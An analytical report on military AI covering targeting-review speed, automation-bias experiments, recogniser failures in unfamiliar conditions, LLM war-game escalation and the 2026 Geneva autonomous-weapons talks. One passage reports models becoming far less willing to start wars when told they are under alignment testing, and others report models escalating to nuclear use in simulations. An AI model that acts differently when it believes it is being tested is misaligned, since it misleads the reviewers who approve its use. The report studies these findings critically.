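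An analyst at US Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN story. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

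CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not give its side. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The case involved an analyst using a chatbot, not a system like Maven or Lavender, so the same problem can arise in any office where people use AI to read and write intelligence.

Human review worked in this case, but very late. Several people had already acted on the report, which they had reason to trust because it looked like every other intelligence report. The officials who stopped the operation discovered the use of AI only when they examined where the report came from. Commanders can't decide to be more careful with a document if they don't know that software wrote it, so a label stating how the analyst produced the report might have helped more than extra time to read it.

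### How long a person has for each decision

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven, aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, according to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At that rate, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Spending five minutes on each would require about 83 people working without pause.

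The corps did not plan on 83 reviewers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an exercise, a 20-person team using Maven matched what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If all 20 only reviewed decisions, at 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In practice some would be running the system or talking to the units that fire, so the reviewers would have less time for each decision.

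The campaign in Iran was much slower than that aim. The table shows the same calculation for the first day and for Maven's capacity of 5,000 targets a day, which GZERO Media attributes to the addition of language models.

| Pace | Decisions per hour | Time for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Iran, first day) | 42 | 86 seconds | 3.5 |
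| 5,000 targets in 24 hours (reported capacity) | 208 | 17 seconds | 17 |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (the corps' aim) | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 83 |

Four people on duty around the clock could therefore have given every first-day target five minutes. Central Command has far more staff than that, so striking 1,000 targets in a day is compatible with careful review. Planners also choose many of the targets for the opening of a war well in advance, so they could have checked those before the day of the strikes.

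Even the aim of 1,000 decisions an hour may be less alarming than it sounds, because Probasco's figure includes decisions to dismiss a target, and a reviewer can reject a detection that is plainly a bus in a second or two. Approving a strike on a house should take longer, because the reviewer has to find out who lives there. The average doesn't separate these two kinds of decision, so an army could reach 1,000 an hour with 950 quick rejections and 50 careful approvals, or by glancing at every target without properly reviewing any.

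The twenty-second figure for Lavender is stronger evidence because it comes from people describing what they did in that time. They said they checked the target's sex and little else. Minab shows that time alone is not enough, since reviewers had years to notice a playground and the entry stayed wrong. For a proper check, reviewers also need recent evidence and the authority to reject a target.

A better test of review would be how often people reject the software's proposals and whether they reject the right ones. An army could measure this by adding known false targets to the queue, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. If reviewers approved a school that testers had relabelled as a barracks, it would not be very reassuring to hear that humans make the final decision. Psychologists have run similar experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion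 despite evidence against it, but neither Israel nor the United States has published such a test of its own targeting staff.

### Whether AI caused the harm

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters. If so, almost every mistaken strike was AI-assisted, even if Maven had no effect on mistakes or prevented many of them. Researchers would need to compare error rates with those of a similar campaign without Maven to find its effect, and no such comparison exists for Iran or Gaza.

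There are other plausible causes. In 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Vetting, the process of checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. Lawfare similarly blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI in it.

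These explanations don't rule out AI as a contributing cause, because AI can let an army strike faster than its safeguards can handle. Suppose one in every 500 entries in a target database is dangerously out of date. An army that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days. If software lets it strike 1,000 a day, it will hit about two wrong ones a day, even if the software makes no errors of its own.

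AI can also make it easier to cut the staff who catch mistakes. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one. If commanders accepted the cut because they expected software to do the work, AI contributed to any harm the other nine people would have prevented. But the administration's decision to end the wider programme suggests it would have cut the team anyway, in which case AI contributed less.

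Some AI checks might have saved the school. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancy. A commander could use Maven this way to reduce mistakes without striking more targets than before. In Iran, the United States used it to strike many more targets, and added more checks of this kind only after the Minab strike.

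### What the ICRC asks for

Droege told the Security Council that the ICRC worries the speed and scale of these systems, combined with automation bias, will reduce the human role to "simple rubber-stamping". The ICRC published the speech as *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*. At the end of the speech, Droege asked for the treaty on autonomous weapons. Droege also asked states to preserve human control and judgement over military AI more broadly, in all decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk, and to hold structured discussions in the Security Council and the General Assembly. Droege did not ask for a treaty on these broader uses.

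Keeping decision-support software separate from autonomous weapons is probably sensible tactics. Such software ranges from Lavender to programs that plot a supply route, so states would first have to agree which programs a treaty covers, and the talks on autonomous weapons have taken years without settling easier points. But the separation leaves a large gap. According to WOZ, the states in Geneva agreed in September 2026 that they were discussing weapon systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The officer who spent twenty seconds on a name in Gaza did intervene in the ordinary sense, and people had approved the site in Minab where the missile hit the school, so the definition seems to exclude both cases.

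A treaty with that boundary could encourage nominal approval. An army with a banned weapon might add a screen where an operator accepts each target, then claim that the treaty no longer applied. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying that an intervention counts only if the person has the information and time to refuse, but that would reopen their dispute over "meaningful" control. Anthropic drew a similar line. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and lost its military work as a result, but it had supplied Claude for a system that helped commanders choose targets.

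Existing law covers decision-support systems, because the duty to verify a target applies whatever tools the attacker uses. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into Minab would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. States could make that duty more exact without mentioning AI, for example by requiring recent imagery for every planned strike on a building or by making vetting compulsory. Either rule would have been more likely to save the school in Minab than a ban on autonomous weapons.

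## Experiments on human supervisors and on AI systems

The ICRC's case for limits depends on the claim that people who use autonomous weapons often cannot foresee what the weapons will hit, or stop them in time. No army has published figures on how well its staff catch a machine's mistakes in war, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Political scientists have measured how often people accept bad advice from a machine. Engineers have tested recognition software on scenes unlike those it was trained on, and several teams have put language models in charge of governments in simulated crises.

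The recognition tests support the ICRC's warning most strongly. The results of the tests on people are less alarming than the ICRC's phrase "rubber-stamping" suggests, at least for people with some training. The war games show that language models can be erratic, but drones do not need language models to recognise tanks.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from pictures of aircraft whether each one belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were obscured. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser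 as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was about 20% for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25% for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants followed a human more often than an algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was still in testing.

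Switching may have been reasonable, however. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing obscured, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. Participants who got every practice round right switched less often than those who got none right. So the study shows how readily people defer to advice, but it is weaker evidence on whether they were foolish to do so.

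It also contains some evidence in favour of working with a machine. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with the most background in AI corrected an error in nearly 70% of the switches they made on AI advice, compared with only about half for those with little background.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52%. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

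Those rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, its advice misled cadets an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2% of the time, after the study adjusted for differences between the groups. The rate must be higher among cadets who had started with the right answer, because those who were already wrong could not switch from right to wrong.

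Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because they count advice as followed only when a person changes their answer. Cadets played 2,360 rounds, half of them easier ones, and received AI advice in 44%, which makes about 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it, which would be agreement with the AI rather than distrust.

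The result on bad advice is more solid and suggests, but cannot prove, that training helps. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. They were also students responding on a screen, with no real aircraft approaching and no lives at risk.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong identification. A human veto helps only when the person has better information or judgement than the machine at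 that moment, and a crew that expects an attack may have neither.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a real system

The experiments closest to actual targeting are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that a military uses to choose targets and ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

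In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a researcher described what appears to be the same experiment, run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The researcher complains that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that this claim is becoming conventional wisdom.

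This seriously challenges the ICRC's worry about rubber-stamping, because the participants came from the military whose officers had described approving names in about twenty seconds. Both accounts could be true, since participants in an experiment have no commander demanding more targets by the evening and know that researchers will look at their answers. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the error lies with whoever wrote the procedures, and a test of individual psychology would not detect it. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted mattered more.

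People can also be wary of a machine without spotting its mistakes. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of the software's proposals at random will prevent some wrongful strikes, but the remaining list will contain the same proportion of errors. According to the abstract, adding explanations of the AI's output reduced the aversion. That would help if the explanations let people tell good proposals from bad ones, but would do harm if they only made people more comfortable with all of them.

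Tests with only a few rounds are also likely to miss the effects of boredom and habit. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The supervisor of a good autonomous weapon might watch hundreds of correct detections before the first wrong one, whereas the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about as often as it was right.

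War on the Rocks (2026) points to a further gap in the experiments. In the usual test, a person sees the alternatives and gives the machine's suggestion too much weight. In a real headquarters, software may have removed some of the alternatives before the commander sees them. The commander could then weigh every remaining option carefully and never learn that there was a better one.

Studies of more senior officers have mostly measured attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Stated trust does not show how often an officer would catch a false target at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

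### Recognition software in unfamiliar places

Engineers measure how much accuracy an image recogniser loses in new conditions by comparing its score on pictures held back from the training collection with its score on pictures from another place, season or camera.

*SULAND v2* (2026) applied this method to software that detects surface landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. Every detector scored lower in the unfamiliar conditions. The drop varied considerably between types of detector, and many of those that scored best in familiar conditions were among the more sensitive to the change. Larger versions of a detector did not consistently do better than smaller ones, so an army could not count on a bigger model to fix the problem.

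Vehicle detectors have the same weakness. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, attribute it to differences in roads, vehicle types, light and camera angle. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests eight detectors on military vehicles seen from the air and the ground, and warns that models trained on civilian pictures may do poorly on military ones. This is a particular concern for cheap drones, because their makers are likely to start from free civilian software.

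Weather also affects accuracy. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, made simulated aerial pictures in six kinds of weather and trained a detector for each, so that researchers could measure the effect of changes in weather. The best public evidence on a system in military use is still the old data on Maven, whose accuracy roughly halved in bad weather.

Engineers can recover some of the loss. Fang and colleagues used generative AI to make artificial pictures of the new area, labelled them automatically and retrained the detector on them. This raised a standard accuracy score by 4% to 23% compared with a detector trained only on the original area. But the method needs some pictures of the new area in advance. An army can get those for a front line it photographs every day, but they are harder to get for a city it has just entered or for decoys the enemy built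 the night before.

A weapon could also check whether the scene looks unfamiliar and hold its fire if it does. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three free tools for detecting when drone pictures no longer resemble the training data. They found a trade-off between how well a tool detected the change and how quickly it responded. Small drones have little computing power, and a drone diving at a target has little time to run the check. Still, a good tool of this kind would weaken the ICRC's argument, because the weapon would hold its fire more often in the places where its users are least able to predict its behavior.

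Most of these tests used civilian or simulated pictures, and armies seldom publish their own tests. The published tests are good evidence that accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions, but they cannot show how much it would fall for a particular weapon.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand civilians

Even if accuracy did not fall, a laboratory score could mislead a commander about what a weapon will hit. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of fighters and mistakes only 1% of civilians for fighters. In an area with 20 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it flags 19 fighters and 10 civilians. If the weapon attacks everyone it flags, about a third of its targets are civilians.

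The result depends heavily on how many civilians are present, as the table shows for the same recogniser.

| Who is there | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of targets | Share of all people classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fighters, 1,000 civilians (a laboratory test) | 950 | 10 | 1% | 97% |
| 20 fighters, 50 civilians | 19 | 0.5 | 3% | 98% |
| 20 fighters, 1,000 civilians | 19 | 10 | 34% | 99% |
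| 20 fighters, 5,000 civilians | 19 | 50 | 72% | 99% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy from the laboratory test and 99% from a trial in the crowded town. The second figure is higher only because nearly everyone in the town is a civilian and the software is good at not targeting civilians. To predict who will be killed, a commander needs to know what share of the people the software targets are civilians. Calculating that share requires an estimate of how many civilians are in the area.

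Unfamiliar conditions make this worse. If snow or strange clothing raised the share of civilians the weapon wrongly flags from 1% to 3%, it would flag 30 civilians out of 1,000, and they would make up 61% of its targets.

To keep civilians to about one target in twenty, the recogniser could misidentify no more than one civilian in 1,000 in the smaller crowd, or one in 5,000 in the larger. By a standard rule of statistics, testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 need the recogniser to classify about 3,000 civilians in a row without a mistake. For one in 5,000, they need about 15,000. They would also have to repeat the test for each kind of place where the weapon might behave differently.

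A human supervisor could greatly improve the result. If someone reviewed all 29 people flagged in the smaller crowd, approved every fighter and rejected nine of the ten civilians, only one target in twenty would be a civilian. But this is probably optimistic. The civilians whom the software flags are likely to be those who look most like fighters, perhaps because they are carrying a long tool, and a supervisor watching the same blurred video will find them harder to recognise than the average civilian.

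A soldier could do worse than the machine in this example. A soldier who spotted 80% of the fighters and mistook 2% of the civilians for fighters would pick out 16 fighters and 20 civilians, which is worse on both counts. This is the best argument for expecting machines to be more precise than people. But soldiers have information that a machine may lack, such as who is shooting at them, and they can wait when they are unsure. A fair trial would let both the soldier and the machine use what they would have in battle.

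The calculation supports the ICRC's proposed limits on where such weapons may be used more strongly than it supports the general claim that users cannot foresee a weapon's effects. With 50 civilians present, the same recogniser would have about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of them, and with none present it would flag none. A commander can therefore foresee the weapon's effects fairly well in an area known to be nearly empty, but not over a busy town.

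### Language models in the war games of 2024

Armies have begun to use language models for planning and for ranking targets, though these models do not steer the drones described so far. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how such models handle a crisis. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for fourteen simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

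All five models in the experiment, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some form, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But no people played the same game, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from the effect of the game. The models playing some of the countries were instructed to change the world order, which might have led human players into conflict too.

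*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with human experts. The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9. The models' tendencies varied by model and with how the researchers wrote the instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated players hardly argued with one another.

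The teams of human experts had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that better information about a weapon will by itself make people more careful about when to use it.

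### Newer models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

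All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, both already extreme. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

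Models show far more restraint in experiments with other designs. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose the most escalatory option in only one of more than 700 decisions about international disputes. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, although the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

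GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the gap between their results. Part of the gap comes from the length of the games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use in each turn would add up to about 28% over a game, still well below the 64% for GPT-5.2. The rest probably comes from the contest, in which a rival kept escalating and every game ended with a winner.

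The benchmark's more useful finding for military planners is how often the models' answers changed when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the possible answers each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The study has no human baseline, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. But an officer who asks a model once will not know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice.

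Compared with people, the newer models do not look uniformly aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and reducing risk. Student teams are a weak standard for how governments behave, so the disagreement does not show that the models chose badly.

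Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. All eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while reminders of legal norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that the language of the prompt also affects how often models recommend a nuclear strike. Armies could write prompts that make the models more restrained, but a careless or aggressive prompt could just as easily make them less so.

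### What the war games can say about weapons

None of these results shows how often a drone will hit the wrong vehicle. A drone's recogniser compares camera pictures with patterns it has learned. It does not interpret briefings or choose a strategy, so a chatbot's tendency to make nuclear threats is no evidence about the recogniser's errors. The results are more relevant to decision-support systems that include a language model. But these systems work with particular documents and instructions, and people check at least some of their output, so a general-purpose model's answers about an imaginary war are only a rough guide to how they will behave.

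Language models can answer differently when they are told they are being tested, which is a problem for testing these systems. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost and the numbers of civilian and military victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average score fell from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 27 to almost zero.

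The sentence also changed which factors most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 with it. Most of this change came from success and public support having less effect, not from civilian victims having clearly more. The experiment used an unusually blunt cue and does not show that any model meant to deceive its testers.

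This problem arises when an army puts a language model into its targeting software, but not with a simple recogniser, which cannot tell when engineers are testing it. Military lawyers could review the system in a trial that it recognises as a trial, and approve it because it was cautious. If the system responds to the setting as these models did, it would give commanders more aggressive advice in war than the lawyers saw.

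## The Geneva talks: what the record shows

By November 2026, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years. Most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty, and they had an agreed text to work from. But they left the conference without a mandate to negotiate, because the CCW works by consensus and Russia would not accept one. The public record is detailed up to September, when delegates explained their positions in open meetings, but much less so for November, when they did most of their bargaining in private.

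### From expert meetings to a draft text

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and held one each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but produced no draft treaty.

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more concrete task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument", while leaving open whether that instrument would be binding, and reporting by the end of 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in remarks the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The formula suited both sides because supporters of a treaty could draft text that read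 like one and opponents could treat that text as guidelines. In den Bosch wrote a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as governments commented.

Support for negotiating from this draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Two months later, a working paper listed 44, including France, Germany and Pakistan (United Nations, 2025). The number passed 70 during a single week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. But these governments had said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument", which falls short of promising to support a binding treaty.

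Votes in the UN General Assembly do not bind the CCW. In 2025, in the committee where all UN members discuss disarmament, 156 countries voted for a resolution that asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for that year's resolution. In August 2026, the campaign had counted 130 governments that wanted a legally binding instrument (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). By that count, at least 33 of the governments that voted yes in October had not asked for a binding treaty.

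### What states agreed on 4 September

The expert group adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, after In den Bosch asked delegates to "stop the clock" and continue into the evening. The following week, he presented the result to the committee preparing the November conference. The main public record of that meeting is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

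The elements begin with a description of the weapons. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, include related prohibitions and regulations, and require "control and human judgement" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. They also list measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

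The description, which took years to agree on, depends on what a system can do. On 4 September, according to the UN transcript, In den Bosch put on record that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. On this reading, a drone with one mode for following an operator's target and another for choosing its own would count as autonomous because of the second mode. Investigators would not have to establish which mode the drone was in, which they usually cannot do.

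In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that only chooses among the vehicles in a column officers have identified falls outside the description, while one sent to attack any tank it finds is covered. A government might argue that the propane tanks at one petrol station are such a group. The Russian drone used in Zaporizhzhia would then fall outside the description, unless it could search more widely.

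The phrase "control and human judgement" looks like a compromise with the United States, which had rejected the term "human control" in March. "Human" now modifies only "judgement". Turkey stated for the record that neither term creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct control of a weapon.

Turkey also attached other conditions to joining the consensus. It said that passages using the word "must" only restate each state's existing obligations, and that it did not accept them as settled customary law. The report recommended that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The 128 parties had agreed on the text, but they had not settled what it would be used for or how much of it was already law.

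### What they cut to get agreement

Austria complained that a few delegations had brought deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Two diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The United States had also formally approached at least six countries for support. One diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted an agreement, which is plausible, since a government that only wanted to block the report would not have needed to lobby for support.

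Brazil gave the most precise list of what was missing from the final text. Earlier versions had required that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that people be able to trace how they were used. These requirements were absent from the final text, which also no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba said explainability and ethical considerations had been lost too, and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. Mexico had wanted firmer provisions on testing and preventing bias.

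Delegations disagreed about how much of the original structure survived. France said the report contained "clear prohibitions" and kept the approach of banning some weapons and regulating others, and Spain agreed. Cuba said this approach was missing. Both descriptions could be fair, because a text can repeat humanitarian law's general prohibitions without including a ban specific to autonomous weapons. The requirement that users understand a weapon's effects also partly preserves predictability, but as a way to reduce risk rather than a condition for using the weapon.

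The removal of the prohibition that Brazil mentioned weakens one argument against a treaty. The ICRC considers that prohibition to be existing law, and the governments that resist a treaty say existing law is sufficient. If they accept the rule, they had little to lose by restating it. They may have objected only to its wording, or they may read present law as permitting more than the ICRC does, in which case the law is less settled than they suggest. The public record does not show which delegation asked for the removal.

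Treaty supporters judged the text adequate. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not reflect all the group's progress but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Cuba took the same view despite its complaints.

### Competing timetables for November

In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year.

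Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, circulated a slower plan on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The plan included five more days in total than the seven countries had proposed, but its deadline was a year later. Both plans were more intensive than the expiring mandate, under which the expert group had met formally for ten days a year.

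The United States wanted the talks to continue for much longer. At the September meeting, its delegate said the group would "almost certainly" need a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. Stanciuc (2026), citing NPR, reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that in November the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

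### Russia's objection and the closed meetings

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session on Monday 16 November in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers at the CCW include states that have not joined it, international organisations and campaign groups. Russia kept out the observers, including the European Union. It had raised a similar objection in 2024.

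The delegates again continued informally. This let them discuss the mandate without first getting Russia's agreement on procedure, but they would still need its agreement to adopt anything. It also kept the bargaining out of public view. Most of what outsiders know about the drafts comes from diplomats speaking to reporters and from Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account is detailed, and the news agencies confirm its main points, but it gives the treaty supporters' version of who was at fault.

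By midweek the supporters seemed to be in a strong position. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), about three-quarters of the parties if all 98 were parties. Most states were willing to accept Peru's 2028 date, while about a dozen preferred the one-year deadline. Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that this decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

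### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The text got weaker from Thursday on. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by that evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate, which would have given the group its old task again. Another option would have replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates also argued about whether the result should make new law or mainly clarify and codify existing law.

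On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few people seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised agreeing to any negotiations.

During the night the supporters retreated from the framework protocol to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions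 and restrictions was gone.

The parties agreed to this version after four o'clock on Saturday 21 November. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and a group of governmental experts is to report in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

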